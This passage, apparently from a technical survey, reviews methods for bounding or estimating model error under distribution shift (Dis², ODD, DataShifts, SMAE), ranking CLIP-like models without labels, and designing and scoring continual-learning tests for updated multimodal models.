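Rosenfeld and Garg's method, Dis², searches for plausible labels that would give the model a high error on Q. It trains a second classifier, the critic, whose predictions replace the missing labels. The disagreement discrepancy is the rate at which the model and critic disagree on Q minus the rate at which they disagree on P. If the critic were always right, this difference would equal the shift gap.

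The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on examples from P and Q, and save its internal features or its scores for the classes.
2. Train a linear critic on these to give the same answers as the model on P and different answers on Q.
3. Repeat with different starting points and settings, and keep the critic with the largest discrepancy on held-out data.
4. Measure the model's error on held-out labelled examples from P, and its disagreement with the critic on held-out examples from P and Q.
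5. Add the discrepancy and a margin for sampling error to the error on P.

With n_P and n_Q held-out examples and an allowed failure probability of δ, the bound is

err_Q ≤ err_P + discrepancy + √( (n_P + 4n_Q) · ln(1/δ) / (2·n_P·n_Q) ).

Suppose a model has 7% error on P, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of examples from P and 20% from Q. With 5,000 examples from each and δ = 1%, the margin is 4.8 points, so the bound is 7% + 18% + 4.8% = 29.8%. With 68 examples from Q, as in the smallest of the paper's tests, the margin would be about 19 points.

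Step 2 needs a training loss that rewards the critic for disagreeing with the model. Some earlier methods reversed the usual loss, but the reversed loss has no limit on how much it rewards strong disagreement. A critic could therefore reach a very low loss through a few examples while agreeing with the model on most of the others. Rosenfeld and Garg's loss compares the critic's score for the model's answer with its average score for the other classes. This loss levels off near zero once the disagreement is clear.

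Like Wang and Mao's divergence, the discrepancy holds the model under test fixed, which makes the bound tighter and easier to compute than one based on the HΔH-divergence. The bound also replaces the joint-error term λ with an assumption that the true labels don't produce a larger discrepancy than the critic does. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that this is equivalent to assuming that the bound itself is true, apart from sampling error. The assumption is still useful because it is easier to judge. The critic is chosen to make the model look bad, whereas the true labels existed before the model was trained and weren't chosen for that purpose.

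In the umbrella example, this reasoning works if the model's features record both umbrellas and the road surface. A critic that correctly identifies the road surface disagrees with the model on 5% of training photos and 70% of new ones. The discrepancy is 65 points, so the bound, before the sampling margin, is 5% + 65% = 70%, which matches the true error. But if the features record only umbrellas, and umbrellas are as common as before, no critic can find any discrepancy, and the bound stays at 5%.

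Dis² also misses pure concept shifts. In the parking-sign example, the distribution of inputs stays the same, so every critic disagrees with the model equally often before and after the city's decision. The bound therefore allows for no increase in error beyond the sampling margin, although the error may rise by 4 points.

### Correcting for overlap

Many inputs occur in both the old data (P) and the new data (Q), so the critic has to agree with the model on daylight photos from P and disagree with it on similar photos from Q. Mishra and Liu (2025) argue in *ODD* that this conflict produces critics that disagree with the model more than necessary, which makes the bound too high.

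Their correction, overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy (ODD), trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, then multiplies the critic's reward for disagreeing on each new example by the probability that the example is new. In the photo collection, an ideal classifier would assign a probability of 0.4 to daylight photos and 0.8 to night photos. The critic is therefore rewarded less for disagreeing on the daylight photos, while the training term for agreeing on old examples keeps its full weight. In 4,000 small artificial datasets, ODD's critics continued to agree with the model on P as the overlap grew, while Dis²'s critics began to disagree.

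The theory behind ODD also assumes that the model's errors within the overlap contribute no more to the total error on Q than on P. This can fail when hard examples become more common. If both day and night photos count as overlap, the assumption implies that error cannot rise, but it rises from 7% to 13%. Giving night photos a weight of 0.8 reduces this problem in practice but doesn't restore the guarantee.

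Mishra and Liu compared the methods on ten image datasets and CivilComments, a text dataset of online comments. Coverage here is the share of shifts on which the true error was no higher than the predicted error. The last two columns are for models with domain-adversarial training, which makes the features of old and new data hard to tell apart.

| Method | Average miss | Coverage | Average miss, adversarial | Coverage, adversarial |
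|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 6.6 points | 29% | 8.3 points | 20% |
| Dis², features | 28.4 points | 100% | 18.9 points | 100% |
| Dis², class scores | 15.3 points | 99% | 8.8 points | 75% |
| ODD, features | 25.4 points | 99% | 16.6 points | 93% |
| ODD, class scores | 11.9 points | 93% | 7.4 points | 73% |

Rosenfeld and Garg's original test used 11 image datasets, including satellite photos and tissue slides, and gave nearly the same results for Dis². With class scores, the average miss was 15.0 points and coverage was 99%. They had predicted that coverage would fall for models trained with domain-adversarial methods, because this training removes the differences a critic needs.

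ODD gives a tighter bound but fails more often. Both methods allowed a 1% failure rate for sampling error, so ODD's failure rate of about 7% suggests that its assumptions did not hold for some of the shifts. In the cases with ordinary training where only ODD failed, it underestimated the error by an average of 2.5 points. Dis² on the features is the better choice for a tester who mainly wants a safe upper bound, but its bound is 28 points too high on average and will often be of little use.

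### Measuring both kinds of shift with labels

*General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2025) introduces DataShifts, an algorithm designed to measure how much the inputs and the labelling rule have each changed. It requires labelled examples from both P and Q.

Earlier bounds compare the two labelling rules at the same input. If scanned documents never occurred in training, the training distribution doesn't define the right answer for a scan, so the average difference between the rules over new inputs could take any value. The average over old inputs has the same problem if the training distribution P contains inputs that are missing from the new distribution Q. The TV bound still holds, because its proof works for any labels the old rule might give the missing inputs, including the new labels, which add nothing to the difference. The bigger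 problem in practice is that a tester can hardly ever compare old and new labels for the same photo.

DataShifts compares labels for similar inputs instead. It uses optimal transport, which pairs old inputs with new ones so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. A small entropy penalty spreads the pairing over several neighbours, which makes the best pairing unique and faster to compute. The input shift, S_input, is the average distance plus the penalty. The label shift, S_label, is the average distance between the distributions of right answers for paired inputs. For absolute error, the bound is

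err_Q ≤ err_P + L · S_input + S_label,

where L is the most that the model's output can change per unit of distance between inputs.

This distance depends on how much the inputs change. In the cat and dog example, where one pixel changes from red to yellow, the TV distance is 1. If that colour change counts as one unit, each image can be paired with its recoloured copy, so S_input is also 1, ignoring the entropy penalty. If the model's probability of "cat" can change by at most 0.02 per unit, the bound limits the rise in its absolute error to 0.02. The bound doesn't apply directly to right-or-wrong scoring, because a tiny change in the input can flip an answer. Calculated limits on L are also usually loose for deep networks.

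Transport distances between samples overestimate the distance between their distributions when the data have many dimensions. Even two samples from the same distribution can be far apart, and with d dimensions, halving this bias takes roughly 2^d times as many examples, or about a million times for d = 20. Chen and Xia therefore split each dataset in half and subtract the squared distance between halves of the same dataset from the squared distance between datasets. If the halves of each dataset are 4 apart and the datasets are 5 apart, the corrected distance is √(25 − 16) = 3.

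Estimates of label shift can also be too high because each example usually has only one label. If the right answer to a question were equally likely to be yes or no in both datasets, paired labels would differ half the time even though the labeling rule hadn't changed. Chen and Xia show that the unavoidable noise in the labels bounds this overestimate.

They tested the method on predicting the temperature stability of enzymes. They trained a small network on one enzyme family and tested it on 179 others, and its errors mostly fell slightly below the estimated bounds. A newer version, *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026), extends the experiments to coloured digits and the PACS image collection.

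DataShifts is more useful for diagnosis than for bounding error, because a developer who has labelled examples from Q can already test the model on them directly. A large label shift suggests that the developer needs new labels, and a large input shift suggests that they need more varied inputs.

### Declining to give a guarantee

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) lets a learning algorithm refuse to give a guarantee. The algorithm receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q, then either returns a classifier with a limit on its error or declines. With high probability, it must meet two conditions:

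- If it accepts, the classifier's error on Q is within the limit.
- If the inputs have the same distribution in P and Q, it accepts.

The second condition rules out an algorithm that always declines. An algorithm that meets this condition may still decline after a harmless shift, such as the change of pixel colour.

One way to decide is to compare averages on the old and new inputs, such as the average of each feature, of products of features, and of these values multiplied by the classifier's answer. For some simple classes of classifier, if enough of these averages agree closely, the classifier's rate of disagreement with any other in the class is guaranteed to be hardly higher on the new inputs than on the old ones. The 2023 paper gives efficient algorithms for halfspaces (linear classifiers), intersections of halfspaces and decision trees. The training inputs must follow a Gaussian distribution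 or be uniformly random strings of +1s and −1s, but the new inputs can have any distribution.

Accepting doesn't mean that the labels are unchanged. In the parking example, the algorithm has to accept because the inputs are the same as before. The standard limit allows for this by including the joint error λ, which cannot generally be estimated without labels from Q:

err_Q ≤ λ + opt + ε,

where opt is the lowest error on P of any classifier in the class, and ε is a small allowance. If P and Q are identical, λ is twice opt, so the limit is three times the best possible error plus ε. For a best possible error of 7%, that is 21% plus ε.

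Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removes opt from this limit. Shift multiaccuracy error compares the classifier h with every classifier f in the class F:

SMAE = max over f in F of ( Pr_Q[h ≠ f] − Pr_P[f is wrong] ).

It is small if h disagrees with each f on new inputs about as often as f is wrong on old ones, or less often. Calculating it requires labels only from P. To turn it into an error bound, compare h with the best joint classifier f*, as in the proof of the HΔH bound. On Q, the two disagree at most SMAE more often than f* is wrong on P, so

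err_Q ≤ SMAE + λ.

If an algorithm reduces SMAE to ε, its error is bounded by λ + ε, which is 14% plus ε in the example with no shift. SMAE is at most the error on P plus the largest disagreement discrepancy over the same class. Dis² avoids adding λ only because it makes a stronger assumption about the true labels.

The new definition also connects this kind of learning to ordinary learning without a shift. Stavropoulos uses the connection to show that even for halfspaces with Gaussian inputs, the running time of a broad class of algorithms must grow at least as fast as d^(c/ε), where d is the number of features and c is a constant. Halving ε therefore squares this lower bound. The results concern two-way classification by simple classes of models, and give no usable guarantee for a deep image network.

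A tester can still decline to estimate the error when the new data looks too different from the old. The hospital that trains a classifier to tell its old scans from its new ones could decide in advance how accurate the classifier must be for the hospital to stop relying on the old error rate. No proof supports such a cutoff, but setting it in advance prevents the hospital from explaining away an inconvenient result.

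### Ranking contrastive models without labels

Someone choosing among dozens of CLIP-like models may only need to know which is best for a particular set of images. Comparing those images with each model's training data is often impractical. *Learning to Rank Pre-trained Vision-Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) ranks the models using only the unlabelled images and the class names.

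The VEGA method ranks models by the sum of two scores. For each model, it assigns each image to the class whose name is closest in the model's feature space. One score measures how closely the images match their assigned names. The other measures whether the relations between classes are similar in images and text, for example whether two breeds of cat are close together in both.

The main test ranked 31 CLIP models on each of ten datasets. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

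| Ranking method | Average τ | Average accuracy of the top-ranked model |
|---|---|---|
| VEGA | 0.62 | 62% |
| Average confidence | 0.55 | 62% |
| Perfect ranking | 1.00 | 66% |

A τ of 0.62 means that VEGA put about 81% of pairs in the right order, compared with about 78% for average confidence. VEGA had no advantage for choosing a single model in this test. In a second test, with 17 models from ten training methods, the top-ranked model averaged 67% with VEGA and 63% with average confidence.

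The first part of VEGA's score is close to average confidence, so a confidently wrong model may rank too high. On handwritten digits, for instance, the model VEGA ranked first out of 31 scored 58%, while the best scored 76%. Ding and colleagues call ranking the models by ImageNet accuracy a strong baseline, but they leave it out of their comparison because it requires labelled ImageNet images. That accuracy is already published for many public models, though, and ID accuracy often predicts OOD accuracy well.

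VEGA doesn't estimate error, so it can't show whether the top model is good enough to use. It could still produce a shortlist, and the tester could then label a few hundred images and compare the shortlisted models on them.

### What is missing for MLLMs

None of this establishes a label-free error bound for an MLLM. The Dis² experiments used only image classifiers, and the ODD experiments added one text dataset. ATC was tested on image and text classifiers, and VEGA on contrastive models that choose from a list of class names.

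Disagreement discrepancy is hard to apply to free-form answers because two different answers can both be right. For example, "a bicycle by a wall" from the critic doesn't contradict "a parked bike" from the model. A tester would need a rule or a judge to decide when answers conflict, and the judge's mistakes could differ between P and Q. Mishra and Liu leave a definition of disagreement for language models to future work.

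Yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions avoid this obstacle because an MLLM answering them acts as a classifier. The critic could be trained on the MLLM's internal features, but the resulting bounds would first have to be checked against true errors on many labelled shifts. The evidence that a simple critic is usually pessimistic enough comes mostly from image networks fine-tuned on P, and an MLLM's features may behave differently.

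For now, a small random sample of labelled examples from Q is often the better choice. If a model gets 13 of 100 wrong, its error is about 13%, give or take 7 points at 95% confidence. That margin is smaller than ODD's average miss of 12 points on image classifiers, and the estimate is valid however the labels changed.

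## Designing and scoring a test for a model that is updated

A single OOD test measures one version of a model on one set of data. Many developers keep training a model as new datasets arrive, a practice called continual learning. Each update can raise accuracy on the new data and lower it on the old. By June, people may be using a different model, and sending it different photos, from those tested in March.

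An updated model also needs to be tested for forgetting, by comparing the old and new versions on the same distribution. The shift gap doesn't measure this, because it compares one model's accuracy on two distributions. Suppose March's model gets 90% of March's photos right, and June's model gets 90% of June's photos right. June's model might still get only 60% of March's photos right, and the tester has to run it on those photos to find out.

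### From distance to forgetting

TV distance is symmetric, so the bound on error also works backwards in time. Call the earliest distribution P₁ and the latest P_T. A model with error e on the latest data has an error of at most

e + TV(P₁, P_T)

on the earliest. In the day and night photo collection, where the distance is 0.3, an updated model that gets 8% of the latest photos wrong gets at most 38% of the earliest ones wrong. If the original model's error on the earliest photos was 7%, the update caused at most 31 points of forgetting.

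This bound holds however the developer trained the model, but it is often loose. If the first dataset contains street photos and the latest contains only X-rays, the total-variation distance between them is 1, and the bound holds even if the model forgets everything about streets.

The right answers may have changed too. In the parking-sign example, an updated model should now answer "no", and a test that keeps the old label "yes" would count this correct answer as forgetting. Testers should relabel such examples before reusing an old test.

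Developers often reduce forgetting through replay, which means mixing stored old examples into the new training data. If a share α of the mixture M comes from P₁ and the rest from P_T, then M(z) − P₁(z) = (1 − α) · (P_T(z) − P₁(z)) for every example z. Every difference in the TV formula shrinks by the same factor, so

TV(M, P₁) = (1 − α) · TV(P_T, P₁).

If old photos make up 20% of the mixture, the total-variation distance falls from 0.3 to 0.24. A model with 8% error on the mixture then has at most 32% error on the earliest photos.

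That is a modest improvement, and replay can guarantee much more when the distance is large. Old examples are part of the mixture, so mistakes on them count towards the mixture's error:

err_P₁ ≤ err_M / α.

Suppose the old and new data have nothing in common, 20% of the mixture is old, and the model gets 3% of the mixture wrong. Even if all its mistakes fall on old examples, it gets only 3% / 0.2 = 15% of the old examples wrong. The distance bound would allow up to 3% + 80% = 83%.

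Both limits use the error on fresh examples from the mixture. A developer who stores 100 old photos and trains on them repeatedly may produce a model that has memorised those photos and forgotten others like them. The old test set therefore has to stay separate from the replay data.

*A Unified Approach to Domain Incremental Learning with Memory* (2023) gives an error bound for a model that learns from a series of domains. The bound includes the error on stored replay examples and a weighted sum of the HΔH-divergences between each old domain and the newest one. The paper's training method estimates those divergences with a classifier trained to tell the domains apart.

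### When the data return to where they started

A data distribution can change every month and still end up close to where it began. The TV distance from the first month's distribution to the last month's is at most the sum of the distances between consecutive months, but it can be far smaller. In this invented collection of street photos, only the share showing snow changes.

| Month | Photos with snow | Distance from previous row | Distance from first January |
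|---|---|---|---|
| January | 40% | – | 0 |
| April | 10% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| July | 0% | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| October | 5% | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Next January | 40% | 0.35 | 0 |

The steps in total-variation distance add up to 0.80, but the two Januaries have the same distribution. A model with 8% error on the second January's photos therefore also has 8% error on the first January's. The bound allows the July version up to 40 points of extra error on January photos. A tester who checks the old data only at the end of the year would miss any such increase.

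The same distinction appears in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023), which chooses how many recent examples to learn from. Using more examples reduces sampling error but brings in older data that may no longer be relevant. The algorithm's error bound includes the largest direct distance between the current distribution and any earlier one in the chosen window, with no need to add up the steps. (Its distance is limited to a chosen class of functions, so it isn't TV distance.)

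The sum of steps can still help describe a training sequence. *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?* (2026), a study of motion forecasting, calls this sum the path length and cites earlier work that relates such a sum to error rates. The same datasets can have very different path lengths in different orders, and a model that goes through larger changes may forget more.

### Setting the rules of the test

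The tester first decides how to divide the data into stages. In a split by task, the model might learn to count cars and then to read signs. In a split by domain, the question stays the same but the data comes from one city after another. In a split by date, the model trains on each month's data in turn.

Splits by task make forgetting easy to see because the changes are abrupt. Splits by date have a lot of overlap between stages, which is usually closer to how a deployed model changes. For a split by date, the tester should also measure each version on the following month's data, since that is the data it will be used on.

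Another choice is whether to tell the model which task each test example belongs to. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recent Advances of Multimodal Continual Learning*, distinguish task-incremental learning, where the model is told the task at test time, from class-incremental learning, where it has to choose among all the classes it has learned. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, divided the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks of five classes and gave their network a separate final classifier for each task. With this split, random guessing is right 20% of the time if the model is told the task, but only 1% if it has to choose among all 100 classes.

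For a contrastive model, naming the task means supplying only that task's class names. For an MLLM, the question usually makes the task clear. The test should give either kind of model no more information than users will.

The rules must also state how much old data a method may keep. Privacy rules or storage limits may rule out keeping any. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method, GEM, stores some old examples and adjusts each training step so that the estimated loss on them doesn't rise. In their CIFAR-100 experiments, increasing GEM's memory from 200 to 5,120 images raised its final average accuracy from 48.7% to 65.4%. If methods have different amounts of memory, the differences in their scores could therefore be mostly due to memory size.

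Computing budgets matter for a similar reason. The table shows final average accuracy in Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's test on handwritten digits, which had 20 tasks, each with the digits rotated by a different angle.

| Training method | One pass per task | Five passes per task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, one task after another | 53% | 43% |
| EWC, which penalises changes to important parameters | 55% | 61% |
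| GEM | 86% | 89% |
| Ordinary training on all tasks shuffled together | 83% | 89% |

EWC's lead over ordinary sequential training was 2 points after one pass and 18 after five, so how useful EWC seems depends largely on the number of passes. Computation also differed between methods given the same number of passes: on these digits, ordinary sequential training took 11 seconds, GEM took 135 and EWC took 169. The networks were tiny by current standards, but a tester can still report the training steps, the total computation and, if possible, the result of retraining on all the data together for a large model.

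If the number of training steps is fixed, the model makes more passes over a small dataset than over a large one. *Memory-Free Continual Learning with Null Space Adaptation for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models* (2025) partly allows for this by using 500 steps per task with five images per class and 1,000 with the full data.

### Choosing the order

If the stages are months, they follow chronological order, but if they are tasks or domains, the tester has to choose the order. *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) found that forgetting increased when two similar tasks were further apart in a sequence. An order that puts similar tasks next to each other may therefore make a method look better than another order would.

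The order of the tasks can also change which method forgets less. *Bisecle* (2025) compares the Bisecle training method with LLaMA-Adapter on questions about videos, using four orders of the same tasks.

| Order | Forgetting, LLaMA-Adapter | Forgetting, Bisecle |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5.6 points | 2.9 points |
| Second | 5.9 points | 7.2 points |
| Third | 7.2 points | 8.9 points |
| Fourth | 12.9 points | 5.7 points |

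Bisecle had higher average accuracy in all four orders but less forgetting in only two. The paper describes it as better on both measures "in most cases", which is true only of accuracy.

Running every order is practical only for short sequences, because eight datasets already have 40,320 orders. *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns* (2026) ran all six orders of three text datasets and kept each dataset's training steps the same throughout. For longer sequences, a reasonable compromise is to use a default order, its reverse and three random orders, as *Hidden Forgetting in Continual Multimodal Learning* (2026) does.

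Rival methods need to be tested on the datasets in the same orders as the new method. *On Token's Dilemma* (2026) reports that its method for vision-language models led to little forgetting in any of three orders of eight datasets. This is good evidence that the method is stable, but it doesn't show that the method would beat others in every order.

### Tests that stay outside the sequence

Updating a pretrained model on new tasks can make it lose abilities it gained in pretraining. Yu and colleagues list this loss as a main difficulty of multimodal continual learning. For example, a CLIP model fine-tuned only to recognise aircraft may get worse at recognising food.

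*Preventing Zero-Shot Transfer Degradation in Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models* (2023) introduced MTIL, a benchmark that measures this degradation with 11 image datasets. The researchers train the model on one dataset at a time and test it on all 11 after each stage. Each dataset measures the model's general ability until the model is trained on it, so after the last stage there are none left to measure it. A tester can solve this by permanently keeping a few tests out of the training sequence. For an MLLM, these might cover text-only questions, questions in other languages and questions it should refuse.

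The replay data must not overlap with these tests. The paper's own training method, ZSCL, uses unlabelled ImageNet photos to keep the updated model's behaviour close to the original's. An ImageNet test of a model updated this way would therefore not be fully independent of its training.

### The accuracy matrix

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato record results in a matrix. After each stage i, they test the model on every task j and write its accuracy as R(i, j). Here is an invented matrix for a model trained on street photos, then shop signs, then scanned documents.

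| Latest training data | Street photos | Shop signs | Scanned documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street photos | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| Shop signs | 70% | 85% | 45% |
| Scanned documents | 65% | 78% | 90% |

The diagonal (80, 85, 90) shows accuracy on each task immediately after training on it. Numbers below the diagonal show how well the model remembers older tasks, and numbers above it show accuracy on tasks not yet trained. Researchers usually reduce the matrix to a few scores:

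- The final average is the mean of the last row.
- Backward transfer is the average change on each older task between its own training stage and the end. A negative value means that accuracy fell.
- Forgetting is the average fall on each older task from its highest accuracy at any earlier stage.
- Accuracy before training is an average over the tasks after the first. For each one, the tester first averages its results from all the stages before its own, so that every task has equal weight. The MTIL benchmark calls this score "Transfer".

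| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final average | (65 + 78 + 90) / 3 | 77.7% |
| Backward transfer | [(65 − 80) + (78 − 85)] / 2 | −11 points |
| Forgetting | [(80 − 65) + (85 − 78)] / 2 | 11 points |
| Accuracy before training | [40 + (50 + 45) / 2] / 2 | 43.75% |

### What each score leaves out

The final average doesn't show which tasks the model does poorly on or whether it used to do better on them. A model that ended with 78%, 78% and 77% would have the same average as this one but no poor result on street photos.

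Backward transfer shows how much accuracy fell but not how high it was. A model that stayed at 50% on every task throughout would have a backward transfer of 0, better than −11, because it learned nothing that it could forget. *Fine-Grained Gradient Restriction* (2024) therefore also reports learning accuracy, the mean of the diagonal, which is 85% here. The three scores fit together exactly:

final average = learning accuracy + (T − 1)/T · backward transfer,

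where T is the number of tasks. In the example, 85 − (2/3) · 11 = 77.7. Two methods with the same final average can thus differ in how well they learn and how much they forget.

In this matrix, forgetting and backward transfer are equal in size and opposite in sign, but their sizes can differ. If accuracy on street photos had risen to 88% in the second row before falling to 65%, backward transfer would still be −11, while forgetting would be (23 + 7) / 2 = 15. Forgetting uses the highest of several measurements, so chance can inflate it, just as it inflates the score of the best of several settings.

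Accuracy before training should be compared with the pretrained model's accuracy, measured before the first update. Suppose the pretrained model scored 60% on shop signs and 58% on scanned documents, an average of 59%. A score of 43.75% would then mean that the updates had lowered accuracy by about 15 points on tasks the model had not yet trained on. If the pretrained model had scored 30% on both, 43.75% would be a gain.

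This baseline can also depend on the order. In the MTIL paper, the original CLIP model averages 69.4% in one order and 65.4% in the other, because the score always leaves out the first dataset. The first order starts with a set of aircraft photos, on which CLIP scores only 24.3%. A comparison between orders should therefore use the change from the original model.

Papers define "forward transfer" even less consistently. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato take accuracy on each task just before the model trains on it and subtract the accuracy of a randomly initialised network. *FreeMOCA* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious code, averages all the numbers above the diagonal without subtracting a baseline. If a random network would score 10% on each task, the first definition gives 32.5 for the example and the second gives 45. Subtracting the pretrained model's 60% and 58% from the results just before training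 would give −16.5. *FreeMOCA* also averages backward transfer over every later stage, which changes the example's backward transfer from −11 to −10.7. Publishing the whole matrix, with a row for the original model, lets readers calculate whichever version they need.

Even the full matrix records only whether answers are right. As the title of *Hidden Forgetting in Continual Multimodal Learning* suggests, a multimodal model could keep its accuracy but stop basing its answers on the right evidence. One simple check is to repeat the old questions after each update with the image removed or replaced. If this changes the updated model's answers less often than it changed the old version's, the updated model may be relying more on the wording of the question.

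### A study of 120 training orders

If training order affects forgetting, a developer who can choose the order would want to predict the best one without training a model in every order. Sekeh and Wisell (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Modal Contributions in Continual Vision–Language Models*, try to do this for CLIP by linking forgetting to "contribution scores", such as the average similarity between one dataset's images and another's texts.

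Their theory defines forgetting as the rise in loss on one dataset after training on the next. Near the point where training on the first dataset ended, the loss has no slope, so the rise is roughly half its curvature times the squared change in the model's parameters, θ. They then assume that one part of the loss has no curvature, the part that turns similarity scores into probabilities. The bound that remains is

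forgetting ≤ −½ · λ_min · ‖θ_new − θ_old‖²,

where λ_min is the smallest curvature of the similarity scores in any direction, averaged over the examples. It contains no distance between distributions, so it is a different kind of limit from the TV bound.

The assumption fails in the study's main experiments. There, CLIP's encoders stay fixed and training changes only a linear classifier, whose scores have no curvature in its parameters. The bound is therefore zero, which rules out any forgetting. But the published table for one CLIP model shows forgetting for all 20 ordered pairs of datasets, with loss increases of 0.27 to 2.07, because the theory leaves out the part of the model where the relevant curvature lies.

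The ordering experiment used five groups of photos from the COCO collection: vehicles, animals, food, indoor objects and sports. Sekeh and Wisell trained a classifier for each group and measured how much the loss on one group rose when they used another group's classifier. For each of the 120 possible orders, they added up the four values for neighbouring groups instead of training a model on the full sequence.

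| Photos | Worst total divided by best, three CLIP models |
|---|---|
| Five groups from COCO | 1.69, 1.73 and 1.79 |
| Five groups of bird species | 1.16, 1.16 and 1.17 |

The paper reports a reduction on COCO of "up to 1.74×", slightly less than the highest figure in its table. At that ratio, the best order leads to about 43% less forgetting than the worst by this measure.

Much of that gap depends on which group the model learns last. The sum never includes forgetting of the last group, because no training follows it. Animals had by far the largest losses, and the 20 best orders all put animals last. For the CLIP model with the ratio of 1.73, the total calculated from the published pairwise losses averages 3.58 over all orders that end with animals and 5.14 over those that end with sports. That difference is about two-thirds of the gap between the best order (3.12) and the worst (5.41).

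The contribution scores hardly predicted total forgetting. On COCO, their correlation with it was between −0.08 and −0.14, so they explained at most 2% of the variation. On the bird photos, the correlation was between 0.16 and 0.25. Sekeh and Wisell are also inconsistent about which sign the theory predicts. In the text, they write that the model should forget less under orders with lower contribution totals, which would be a positive correlation, but in a table caption they write that the prediction is negative. They call the best order "contribution-guided", but they chose it using the measured losses.

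They also trained a model through full sequences, which is the more relevant test. On COCO, the best order reduced the total loss of accuracy by 10%, from about 50 points per earlier group to 45. On the bird photos, it made no difference. Final average accuracy on COCO was only 21% in the best order and 17% in the comparison order, because the model used one shared classifier that mostly kept what it had learned from the last group. The improvement could therefore be largely due to which group came last.

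These results are for fixed encoders. When the researchers also trained the encoders, forgetting on the bird photos was about 14 times as large, and the worst order's total was only 5% to 8% above the best order's. They had not yet reported the equivalent COCO results. A developer can shortlist orders with little compute by adding up pairwise losses, but would still have to train the model in a few of them to check the ranking.

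## What tests of updated multimodal models have found

Even a single update can change a model's accuracy on data it didn't train on. Tests of single updates mostly compare two fine-tuning methods, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). In SFT, the model learns to reproduce a given answer to each question. In RL, it writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

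### One update, then a changed rule or image

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on Llama-3.2-Vision, a model with 11 billion parameters. In one task, the model sees four playing cards and has to write an equation that combines their values to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the out-of-distribution test. In another task, the model follows directions through city streets. It learned to answer with compass directions such as "north" in training, but had to use relative ones such as "left" in the test. Two more tests kept the rules and changed the images, from black cards to red ones and from New York to other cities.

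| OOD test, with images | Starting model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Relative directions (share of correct steps) | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| New card colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| New cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

SFT and RL started from the same model and used equal computation. SFT lowered OOD accuracy in all four tests and RL raised it.

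The prompt always stated the current rule, so this was a text shift, and the right answer to a given prompt never changed. But the rule never varied in training, so a model could ignore it there and still answer correctly. A model that still counts a king as 10 is using a shortcut, like the model that relied on umbrellas. RL gained only 3 points on the new card values, so it didn't remove this problem.

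With card images, SFT did worse than RL even on the training rule, and ten more runs with other settings didn't fix this, so the card rows partly compare a successful training run with an unsuccessful one. RL also needed some SFT first. Without it, the model's output in the text version of the card game was so rambling that the program could not find an answer to score. After too much SFT, RL could not restore OOD accuracy, and the model kept applying the training rule.

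Chu and colleagues also found that RL helped more when the model had more chances to revise its answer after a program checked it. In the text card game, RL raised accuracy on the new values by 0.5 points with one round of checking and by 6.0 points with ten. Users without such a program may see less benefit.

### The training method or the choice of examples

RL may also do better because of which examples it learns from. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, make this argument for a common RL method called GRPO. For each question, GRPO samples several answers, eight in this case, and gives each one an advantage:

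advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores.

If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and two of the eight are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less so. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns almost nothing from the question. GRPO therefore skips the easiest and hardest examples, while SFT trains on all of them.

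To test this, the researchers trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on 10,000 photos from 100 ImageNet categories. The OOD tests were ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, paintings and other renditions, and ImageNet-A, which contains photos chosen because an older classifier got them wrong. In a separate experiment, they trained the models on RefCOCO to draw a box around a described object. The OOD tests for this task were Ref-L4 and Lisa, which have different kinds of images and descriptions. "Hard" examples are those that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. The table shows results for the larger model.

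| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | RefCOCO | Ref-L4 | Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.3% | 57.3% | 41.1% | 85.0% | 69.3% | 68.7% |
| SFT on all examples | 93.7% | 49.6% | 39.1% | 90.0% | 72.2% | 69.6% |
| RL (GRPO) | 90.8% | 51.4% | 43.7% | 89.9% | 71.6% | 71.3% |
| SFT without hard examples | 91.4% | 55.9% | 44.6% | 89.8% | 73.4% | 70.5% |

Hard examples made up 13.5% of the ImageNet training photos, but leaving them out raised accuracy on ImageNet-R by 6 points. Over the four OOD tests, SFT without hard examples averaged 61.1%, compared with 59.5% for RL and 57.6% for ordinary SFT. (The paper reports 62.1% for the first figure, which doesn't match its own results for the four tests.) The effect was much clearer for classification than for drawing boxes, where RL did best on Lisa. The smaller model also did better on both box tests after RL. All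 three kinds of training left the larger model less accurate on the renditions in ImageNet-R than it was before training.

Hard examples may do harm because some have wrong or ambiguous labels. Lu and colleagues found that hard examples change the model more than other examples do, and suggest that the model may overfit to noise in them. Relabeling these photos by hand and repeating the training would show how much of the harm comes from the labels.

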